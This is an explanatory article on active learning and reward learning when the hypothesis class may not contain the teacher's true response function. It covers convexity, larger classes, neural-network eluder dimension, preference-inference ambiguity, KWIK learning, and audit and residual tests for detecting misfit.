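Many practical algorithms fit probabilities or scores by regression and derive labels from them. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) replaces realizability with a weaker condition on the teacher and studies what such methods can achieve when the class is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two candidates is also a candidate. The linear class is convex because the average of two lines is a line, but the logistic class isn't, since the average of two logistic curves is generally not logistic.

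A short calculation shows why convexity helps. Let g be the candidate with the smallest average squared error for some fixed mix of questions. If the class is convex, every other candidate f satisfies

average of (f − g)² ≤ squared error of f − squared error of g

so a candidate that fits almost as well as g must be close to g. Under realizability, this holds because g is f* itself. With a convex class, it holds for any teacher. Without convexity it can fail, as with the earlier teacher who says yes half the time: the constants 0.3 and 0.7 fit her equally well and yet are far apart. Adding all the constants in between makes the class convex, and 0.5 becomes the single best fit.

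Convexity alone is not enough, though. The set of all constant probabilities is convex, but it gave opposite labels for different mixes of type A and type B flips. The best fit is unique for each mix, but it changes with the mix. A convex class therefore still needs a condition on the teacher to ensure that the best fit gives the right labels on the items the learner asks about.

### The cost of caution when the class is right

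*Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues, 2021) shows that agnostic algorithms cannot be minimax-optimal when realizability holds, so an agnostic method is not always the safer choice. If the class contains the truth, an algorithm that must also work when it doesn't will need more questions in the worst case than one that relies on the assumption.

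An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A teacher rates 1,000 flips from 0 to 10, always giving the same flip the same rating, and the learner has to find her favourite. Every candidate response function in the learner's class gives one flip an 8 and all the others a 6. There are also ten yes-or-no items, and each candidate's answers to them give the number of its top-rated flip in binary. If the class contains the teacher's response function, the learner can stop after asking about these ten items, because her answers give the number of her favourite flip, such as 317.

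A learner that must find every possible teacher's favourite flip has to ask about all 1,000 flips, even if this teacher fits the class exactly. It can ask about flip 317 and confirm the 8, but any flip it hasn't asked about might be a 10. A learner that assumes the teacher fits its class asks 990 fewer questions, but it will miss flip 400 if the teacher would have given it a 10.

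## Does a larger hypothesis class solve the problem?

If the class may leave out the person's response function, the obvious remedy is a bigger class. The price is that each answer then settles less about the other items. (The calculations with flips are again original.)

When the learner searched for a cutoff, it asked the teacher who approves flips 301 to 700 out of 1,000 ten questions and mislabelled 300 flips. If the hypothesis class contains every unbroken band of flips, the learner can label all 1,000 correctly with 19 questions, nine more than before. It first asks about flip 500, which she approves. Her band must therefore start somewhere from 1 to 500 and end somewhere from 500 to 1,000, and nine questions are enough to find each end.

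She is an easy case because her band is wide. Under the cutoff rules, her approval of flip 500 also settled every flip above it, but with bands it settles only flip 500. A learner that has not yet found a flip in the band learns very little from each rejection. As before, a minimum width limits the number of questions. If the band has at least ten flips, the learner can ask about every eighth flip and then search for the two ends, which takes at most 131 questions. If the teacher approves only one flip, the learner may need to ask about all 1,000.

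The larger class also requires more questions for people whom the smaller class already fits. If a teacher rejects every flip, both classes contain her rule, but the learner needs 1,000 questions to identify it with bands and at most ten with cutoffs.

If the hypothesis class contains every possible labelling, it contains the labelling of any teacher who always judges the same flip the same way. But the learner then can't infer anything about one flip from the teacher's answers about others, so it has to ask about all of them.

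| Class | Candidates | Teacher who approves 301 to 700 | Teacher who rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | 1,001 | 10 questions, 300 labels wrong | 10 questions |
| Bands | 500,501 | 19 questions | 1,000 questions |
| All labellings | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 questions | 1,000 questions |

Many of the queries that bands require are needed only to get every label right. If the designer accepts up to ten mistakes, the learner can ask about only every eleventh flip. If the teacher rejects all 90 of these, any band the learner has missed contains at most ten flips.

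Noise also narrows the difference in how many questions the classes need. Hanneke and Yang find that when near-ties are common enough, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number. Bands then lose most of their extra difficulty, because the learner uses most of its questions on cases where the teacher is undecided.

### The price of extra features

Kong and Yang's bound grows with dim²(F)/Δ², so a class with ten times the dimension has a bound about a hundred times as large. Designers can easily increase the dimension that much. A weighted sum of features cannot describe a teacher who cares about height only when the landing is upright, unless the designer adds the product of height and uprightness as a feature. A cautious designer might add the square of every feature and the product of every pair. That turns 10 features into 65 and multiplies the bound by about 42,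 or turns 100 features into 5,150 and multiplies the bound by about 2,650.

These figures are an upper bound, and the number of answers actually needed may grow more slowly. For the class of all response functions on 1,000 flips, the dimension at a fixed scale is 1,000, so with a margin of 0.3 the expression dim²/Δ² comes to about 11 million. But a learner could ask about each flip 35 times, for a total of 35,000 answers, and take the majority answer for each flip. If the teacher gives her usual answer at least 80% of the time, all 1,000 labels are then correct with a probability of about 97%.

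Extra features can also weaken the guarantee if the class is still wrong. The error that more questions cannot remove is about ζ√d, where ζ is the misspecification level and d is the dimension. Going from 10 to 65 features multiplies √d by about 2.5, so ζ has to fall by more than that factor before the guarantee improves. If only the interaction between height and uprightness was missing, ζ falls to zero and the extra features are worth adding. If the original features leave out which way the robot faces, their squares and products may not help at all.

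### Why the bounds say little about neural networks

Designers who don't trust hand-picked features usually turn to neural networks. A large enough network can approximate almost any continuous function of its inputs, so if the inputs contain what the person cares about, the hypothesis class plausibly comes close to containing the person's true response function. But even a tiny network defines an enormous class by the measure that the bounds use.

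One common kind of neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs x, adds an offset b, and replaces negative results with zero:

f(x) = max(0, ⟨θ, x⟩ + b)

If the offset is strongly negative, the neuron outputs zero for almost every item. It responds only when the inputs point in nearly the same direction as its weights θ. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* calculates how many of these small regions fit side by side. With d inputs, and weights and offset of total size at most R, there are at least

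(R/4ε)^(d/2)

items for which the class contains a separate neuron that outputs ε on that item and zero on all the others. With 20 inputs, R = 40 and ε = 1, that is 10 billion items.

This is the same problem as with the teacher who approves a single flip, on a far larger scale. With cutoffs, only the eluder dimension (roughly, how many items in a row can still surprise the learner) was large, and binary search needed few queries because it adapted to the answers. Here the star number is also at least 10 billion, so adapting doesn't help in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the flat part of the neuron's response, where the learner gets hardly any information about the weights from an output of zero. The number of weights isn't the cause, since a linear function of the same 20 inputs has an eluder dimension of order 20.

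Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove that the eluder dimension of one-layer networks grows at least like (1/ε)^(d−1) as the scale ε shrinks. Kong and Yang's definition lets ε go to zero, so under it these networks have infinite dimension when d is at least 2, and Kong and Yang's theorem gives no finite bound on the number of questions.

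Guarantees for reinforcement learning can become uninformative in a similar way. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a typical bound on the total loss over T rounds, which grows like the square root of T times the eluder dimension. At the scale ε = 1/T, the eluder dimension is at least of order T^(d−1), where d is the number of inputs. With three inputs, the bound therefore grows like T^1.5, which for large T exceeds T, the most a learner can lose if it loses at most 1 per round.

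A larger hypothesis class can make learning much slower even when the true reward function is simple. Dong and colleagues consider a reward that is exactly linear in the action and a learner that observes rewards without noise. With a linear class, d well-chosen trials would identify the reward function, where d is the dimension of the action. They instead give the learner a class of two-layer networks that also contains the true function, so realizability still holds. The learner always tries the action with the highest reward that any remaining candidate allows. They prove that this learner needs exponentially many trials, because some remaining network always predicts a high reward in a small region the learner hasn't visited, and each failed trial rules out only a tiny share of such networks.

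The problem is partly due to the optimistic algorithm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also finds an exponential eluder dimension for a single neuron, but notes that the measure can be overly pessimistic and that a different algorithm does better on the class it considers. For one-layer networks with an offset, though, Dong and colleagues show that every algorithm needs exponentially many trials in the worst case to find a nearly best action. Their own method has a weaker goal, which is to find an action that no small change would improve, and it can do this efficiently for two-layer networks.

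A network may still learn a real person's preferences from a few answers, because the proofs concern the person whose preferences are hardest to learn. Hardly anyone rejects everything except one isolated kind of flip. Training also seems to favour smooth functions over isolated spikes, and measures of the hypothesis class alone don't capture this tendency. If a network does generalise from a few answers, much of its success is due to this tendency and very little to f* ∈ F.

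### Active querying with networks in practice

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested active querying with small neural reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, including robots that run, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each learner started with eight labelled comparisons and could request 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips. A program supplied the answers by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the task's known reward.

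To choose questions, a learner needs an estimate of where its predictions are uncertain. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the network's weights and updates it after every answer. To limit computation, it lets the several thousand weights vary in only 200 directions. It then draws 100 networks from the distribution and selects the pair for which the answer should reveal most about the weights. The sampled networks make confident but conflicting predictions on such pairs.

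Zhou and Biyik compared this method with four others, running each with actively chosen questions and with random ones. The score measures how quickly the model's predictions improve on 3,000 unseen comparisons.

| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Gain of active over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
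| Dropout: one network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace: a bell curve around the fitted weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Active questions clearly helped three of the five methods. They helped the ensemble of five networks most, but PreferenceEKF with active questions still scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble. PreferenceEKF gained only about 0.01 from active questions, so it would have beaten the active ensemble even with random ones. The choice of model therefore mattered more here than the choice of questions. With two other common selection rules, active questions didn't beat random ones for either PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling.

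After only 68 comparisons, robots trained on the learned rewards performed about as well as robots trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. The five methods led to similar behaviour even though their prediction scores differed. An infinite worst-case bound is therefore a poor guide to these tasks. But PreferenceEKF needs so few comparisons partly because it shrinks the class again, since 200 directions around a fitted starting point cover only a small part of what the network can represent.

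The simulated answers also came from the same kind of formula the learners used, which makes realizability nearly true by design. When Zhou and Biyik instead used comparisons from a crowd of human annotators, no method predicted the answers well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They suspect that the annotators had conflicting preferences. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish disagreement between annotators from other ways human answers depart from the model.

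### Many goals behind the same answers

The drawback of a larger class discussed so far is that it makes a person's answers harder to predict. A designer may also want to know what the person is trying to achieve, and a larger class can make that harder to learn even with unlimited data.

Suppose a teacher approves clean landings and rejects crashes. The natural explanation is that she likes clean landings and answers sensibly. She could also like crashes and always choose the answer that serves her goals worst, or have no preference and answer by habit. A hypothesis class that allows any reward and any way of turning rewards into answers contains all three explanations. They give exactly the same f*, so asking more questions cannot distinguish between them.

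*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) makes this argument about behaviour in general. In the paper, a planner is a decision procedure that takes a reward and returns behaviour. Many planner-reward pairs fit any observed behaviour, including some with very different rewards.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't rescue the natural reading. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and the argument runs as follows:

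1. Any pair that fits must be at least about as complex as the behaviour itself, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour.
2. A program that reproduces the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become a planner that ignores its reward. A few extra lines can also turn it into a reward for doing exactly what the person does, combined with a perfectly rational planner.
3. These two empty explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
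4. The true pair probably needs a longer program, since it also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes.

The first three steps are close to unavoidable. The fourth is a judgment about people, and the argument needs it to show that simplicity favours the wrong answer. Even without the fourth step, simplicity doesn't settle the matter. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it again before acting, takes only a few more lines of code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person who wants clean landings from one who wants crashes and always acts against her own interests.

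This is harmless for Kong and Yang's labelling task, which needs only the teacher's usual answers, but it matters when a robot has to pursue the teacher's goals in situations where her answers would be mistaken.

We can rule out some interpretations of the teacher's behaviour using what we already know about people. If we assume that she is usually roughly rational, we can reject the interpretation that she always works against her own goals. Knowing her goal in a few tasks also helps. If she wants clean landings in one task and acts to achieve them, a learner that assumes she plans the same way in other tasks can infer her goals there.

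Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around small grids. A neural network learned the planner without being told which bias to expect. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards for some tasks. In the other, it started from a nearly optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

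In simulations, learning the planner could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. This is evidence that modest assumptions can remove some of the ambiguity, although simulated people with one simple bias each are an easy test. The network was only an approximate planner, however, and replacing an exact planning algorithm with it lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners need a middle ground between flexible models and what we already know about human biases. For example, a designer could let the learner estimate how strongly a person discounts the future while keeping the rest of the planner fixed. This adds one unknown number to the hypothesis class instead of every possible way of making decisions.

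## How can a learner find out that its class is wrong?

An active learner usually has some measure of its own uncertainty, but this measure only compares the members of F with each other. Uncertainty can therefore be low when every member is wrong, as happened to two learners described earlier. Kong and Yang's bonus was zero at a point where every line in the class was wrong about the stricter teacher, and binary search ended with no uncertainty and 300 wrong labels.

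To find such errors, someone has to compare the learner's predictions with the person's answers. Active learners do little of this, because they avoid questions whose answers they think they can predict. (Calculations below without a named source are original.)

### A learner that may say "I don't know"

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a closely related problem, inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system should notice when its training data don't settle the right answer in a new case, and alert a person. For example, if every good flip in the data was both high and upright, the data don't settle whether a high but tilted flip is good.

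*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had already turned this demand into a formal framework called KWIK. Items arrive one at a time, and the learner must either predict the answer to within ε or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also be bounded. The framework makes no assumption about how the items arise, so it suits learners whose own behaviour determines what they see.

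In their example, a program has to find the cheapest of three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, the program knows that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A learner that guesses a weight of 1 for every feature fits both observations, but it estimates the top route at 14 and never tries it, although the true cost is 12. A KWIK learner works out by subtraction that a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, and it recognises that it can't work out the cost of (0, 0, 1). The top route contains a (0, 0, 1) stretch, so the program tries it.

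The subtraction is valid only if costs are weighted sums. If the second and third features carry a surcharge when the first is absent, the stretch might cost 5, but the program would still predict 2 instead of answering "I don't know". Li and colleagues make realizability part of their definition. They want the limit on "I don't know" answers to hold even if the true function is outside the class, but accept that the predictions may then be inaccurate. A wrong class therefore won't show up as more "I don't know" answers than the limit allows.

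The enumeration algorithm keeps a version space, the set of candidates consistent with all the answers so far. If this set becomes empty, the class is certainly wrong. With yes-or-no answers, however, this never happens, because each question splits the remaining candidates, as in binary search, and either answer leaves at least one.

Richer answers can reveal that the class is wrong. Another of the paper's algorithms locates an unknown point on a plane from its distances to known points. Each distance places the unknown point on a circle around a known point, and three distances are enough to locate it. A teacher might rate flips by their distance from an ideal height and tilt. If two flips are 10 apart and she puts them at distances of 2 and 3 from her ideal, the two circles don't meet, so no ideal point fits her answers.

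Li and colleagues also run several classes side by side. In one example, the first two answers are 2 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 8. Both a straight line and the distance from the point 4 fit these answers. At x = 1, the line predicts 5/3 and the distance predicts 3, so the learner asks for the answer there. The answer is 3, which eliminates the lines. A learner that considered only lines would have predicted 5/3 with confidence. The method can't detect a mistake that every class in the collection makes.

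The memorization algorithm is at the far end, since it predicts only what it has already seen. Without noise it is never wrong, but it may have to ask about every item. The paper's example is a bar where one troublemaker starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, a learner that assumes this pattern has 90 combinations of troublemaker and peacemaker to consider, while memorization may have to ask about all 1,024 possible groups. But if the bar has two troublemakers, the learner that assumes only one may see one of them start a fight and then confidently predict no fight when the other is there.

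A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" very often, even when its class is right. For rules that require several features to be present at once, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, where n is the number of features. A KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" about a million times.

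Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, drop the requirement that the class represent the environment without error. They show that an efficient learner under this weaker requirement still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Tolerating errors might slow a learner down because each answer eliminates fewer candidates. For example, if candidates may be off by one point on a ten-point scale, an answer no longer rules out those that miss it by a point or less. This tolerance also doesn't help if the closest candidate is off by three points.

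### What Kong and Yang's validation step tests

When the noise margin is unknown, Kong and Yang's program halves its guess Δ′ until f̃ is more than Δ′/2 away from 1/2 on every item in the pool, and then accepts the labels. (This follows Kong and Yang's explanation. The inequality in their printed pseudo-code is reversed.)

Under realizability, the check works even when the guess is too large. For each guess, the program asks enough questions to bring the fitted function f̃ to within Δ′/2 of f* on every item, so if f̃ is further than that from 1/2, f* must be on the same side of 1/2. Without realizability, the check measures only how far f̃ is from 1/2.

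A pool of four flips, with x = −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, shows the difference. The teacher approves the last flip 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner uses the linear class, so it asks only about the two ends, and with enough answers it fits a weight of 0.8. Its predictions are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The first guess, Δ′ = 1/2, fails because the two middle predictions are only 0.2 away from 1/2. The second guess, 1/4, requires a distance of only 0.125, so the program accepts the labels, including "good" for the flip at 0.5, which the teacher rejects 90% of the time.

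The check can also fail forever. If the pool contains a flip at x = 0, every line predicts exactly 1/2 there, so no guess passes, whatever the teacher thinks of that flip. Each halving of the guess quadruples the bound on the number of questions. A designer who sees the guesses shrink can't tell whether the teacher is undecided or the class is wrong.

### Random audit questions

The most direct check is to ask the teacher about some randomly drawn flips once the labels are final. The learner doesn't need a theory of how its class might be wrong. The check also tests what matters for labelling, so the logistic teacher would pass even though her response function is outside the linear class.

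If the teacher always answers the same question the same way and a share ε of the learner's labels is wrong, the chance that n random questions miss every error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The learner needs about 3/ε questions to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Share of wrong labels | Audit questions for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Nine questions would probably have exposed the cutoff learner's 300 wrong labels. But a binary search reaches an error of 1% with about seven questions, and checking that result takes 299. The number of checks grows with 1/ε, as it does in passive learning, so the audit cancels most of the reduction in questions from active learning. Drawing without repetition from a list of only 1,000 flips reduces the 299 to 258. Kong and Yang's theorem guarantees that every label is right, and if just one label on that list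 were wrong, the designer would have to check 950 flips for a 95% chance of finding it.

Noise makes small errors much harder to find. If the teacher gives her usual answer 80% of the time, she contradicts even a perfect set of labels in 20% of cases. If 1% of the labels are wrong, she contradicts them in 20.6% of cases. Detecting that difference reliably takes almost 50,000 single answers, and the designer must also know in advance that the noise is exactly 20%. It takes fewer answers, about 8,700, to ask about each of 299 random flips 29 times and use the majority answer, with a false alarm in about 4% of audits.

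An audit also covers only the pool the designer samples from, and it can miss the few items that a robot planning for high reward will seek out.

### Repeated questions and residuals

If a person's answer contradicts the fitted function, the answer may be noise or the function may be wrong. Repeating the question helps to separate the two, because averaging the answers reduces noise but not misfit. This takes many answers. Li and colleagues' bound for estimating the bias of a coin implies that 185 independent answers are enough to estimate the probability of a yes for one item to within 0.1, with 95% confidence.

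A designer can often pool evidence from many items by averaging residuals. A residual is an answer (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. If the predictions are right, the residuals average about zero in any group of items that the designer picks beforehand.

The teacher in the earlier example approves type A flips 90% of the time and type B flips 20% of the time. With random questions, the learner fitted her answers with a constant of 0.41, so the residuals average 0.49 for type A and −0.21 for type B. They average exactly zero over all flips, so a designer who checks only the overall average would miss the misfit, but one who splits 100 answers by type would see it easily.

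The split works only if someone recorded the type. If nobody did, asking the teacher about each flip twice can still reveal that the class is missing something. A teacher with a constant probability of 0.41 would give the same answer both times about 52% of the time. This teacher repeats her answer 72% of the time, because she is fairly consistent about each flip. Fifty flips with two answers each would usually show the difference. The designer would then know that the teacher responds to something the class ignores, but not what it is.

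This test relies on independent answers. A teacher who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look too consistent even if the class is right, so the designer should leave some time between the two questions. The designer can also test whether answers change over time. The tiring teacher approved 70% of borderline flips early in the session and 40% later, so comparing 50 answers about such flips from each end would probably reveal the drift. A larger class wouldn't help in that case if its functions still depended only on the flip.

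Sometimes the answers to the learner's own questions are enough to show that its class is wrong. For the stricter teacher, Kong and Yang's algorithm asks only about the two ends. She says yes 80% of the time at one end and 7% at the other. Every line in the class predicts probabilities for the ends that add up to 100%, so if each end gets the same number of questions, the residuals average about −0.06. After about 250 answers, this average is three standard errors from zero, and the designer can reject the linear class, even though the bonus doesn't indicate a problem.

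The teacher with the pool of four flips would pass the same residual test. A line with a weight of 0.8 fits her answers at the two ends perfectly, and the misfit is at x = 0.5, where the learner never asked. A residual test can only find misfit among the questions someone asked, so it works best on answers from an audit.

### A robot that learns less from what it can't explain

Some learners continuously check for misfit and adjust how much they learn from each input. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, study a robot arm that is carrying a cup when a person standing next to it pushes it away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for the cup's distance from the table, which the push also reduces. A learner that doesn't check for misfit concludes that she wants the cup kept low.

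Their remedy uses the fact that people don't push harder than they need to. If she had wanted the cup lower, a smaller push straight down would have done the job. The robot therefore treats a wasteful push as a sign that she meant something outside its class. After each push u, it proceeds as follows:

1. Work out how the push would change the features of the planned path.
2. Find the smallest push u* that would have changed them by the same amount.
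3. Estimate how well the class explains the push, by β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of a push.
4. Convert β̂ and the change in features into a probability p that she meant to correct something the robot knows about.
5. Update the weights: new weights = old weights − α · p · (change in features), where α sets the speed of learning.

For an arm with seven joints, a push with a squared size of 10 gives a β̂ of 3.5 if the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, and about 0.44 if that squared size is 2. This learner ignores a push when p is zero, whereas an ordinary learner always sets p to 1.

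Step 4 requires examples for which the designer already knows the answer. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one named feature each time, then computed β̂ for different sets of features that the robot might know. β̂ was significantly higher when the set included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017).

They then tested the method on another task with 12 participants, aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had a technical background. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Every participant saw the desired path beforehand and used both learning methods without knowing how they worked. The researchers measured regret as the difference between the features of the desired path and those of the actual path.

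When the robot lacked the feature, the cautious method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods didn't differ detectably (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the method only kept the robot from learning something else by mistake, and the robot still couldn't learn what they cared about. The study is small, and the designers had calibrated β̂ on the same kind of arm and corrections, a match that isn't guaranteed for a robot in someone's home.

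The same idea works for whole demonstrations, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues showed in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). There the robot keeps a joint belief over the weights θ and a confidence β:

P(demonstration | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the demonstration under θ)

A high β means the person acts almost exactly as θ predicts, and a β of zero means her actions look random. Multiplying θ by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the predictions unchanged, so β has a definite meaning only once the length of θ is fixed. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask what the person means, or disregard the input.

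They tested this with 12 people, who gave demonstrations to a robot that knew three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Was the feature in the class? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
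| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a typical single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

The third row is the dangerous case because the robot had no reason to doubt its class. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis explained them well. In the last row, the class was right, but the demonstrations looked noisy because people lowered the cup gradually, while the mathematically best path moves it down at once. A low β can therefore mean either that the person is clumsy or that the class is wrong. Bobu and colleagues also expect misfit to be harder to notice in richer classes, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input, and only many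 varied inputs together can rule out every hypothesis.

A single yes-or-no verdict contains far less of this information than a push along seven dimensions, which can be wasteful in a way that a "yes" can't. With verdicts or comparisons, the learner has to estimate β from a pattern across many answers, then repeat questions to tell whether a low value comes from noise or from misfit.

### Questions chosen to contradict the class

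Bayesian experimental design chooses the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about which candidate is right. If all candidates predict the same answer to a question with certainty, the expected gain is zero, so the method never asks it. A designer can change this by adding a candidate that stands for "none of the above".

For the list of 1,000 flips, the learner could give a probability of 95% to the cutoff rules and 5% to a catch-all, under which every flip's label is an independent coin toss. The first question of the binary search has an expected gain of almost one bit, so the learner begins with the search as before. After ten answers, one cutoff remains, but the learner has almost no evidence about whether its class is right. The probability of the catch-all has only fallen from 5% to 4.9%, because ten coin tosses would produce that series of answers almost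 as often as a cutoff drawn at random would.

An ordinary design would now stop. With the catch-all, every flip the learner hasn't queried still has an expected gain of about 0.12 bits, so it goes on to query flips whose labels the last cutoff rule already predicts. A single label that contradicts the rule eliminates it. Each label that agrees with the rule halves the odds of the catch-all, and after seven agreements its probability is about 0.04%.

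The learner is confident too early, because if 1% of the labels are wrong, seven random questions reveal none of the errors 93% of the time. The catch-all describes a teacher whose labels have nothing to do with cutoffs. The learner soon rules her out, but it has no candidate for a teacher who nearly fits a cutoff. If the designer instead adds a candidate under which each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, each agreement reduces that candidate's odds by only 1%. Reducing them by a factor of 20 then takes 299 agreements, the same number as in the audit.

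Another approach is to make the candidates' predictions less confident. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* found that, for linear models, classes that allow for more noise suffer less from the distortion that selective questions cause. Allowing for more noise limits the damage from a wrong class, but it also makes the misfit harder to detect, because a noisier model assigns higher probability to answers that contradict it.

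A designer who suspects a particular flaw can test for it with far fewer than 299 questions. If she thinks the teacher may dislike very high flips, she can add bands to the candidates and ask one question about the highest flip on the list. If she is right, the answer will contradict the cutoff rule.
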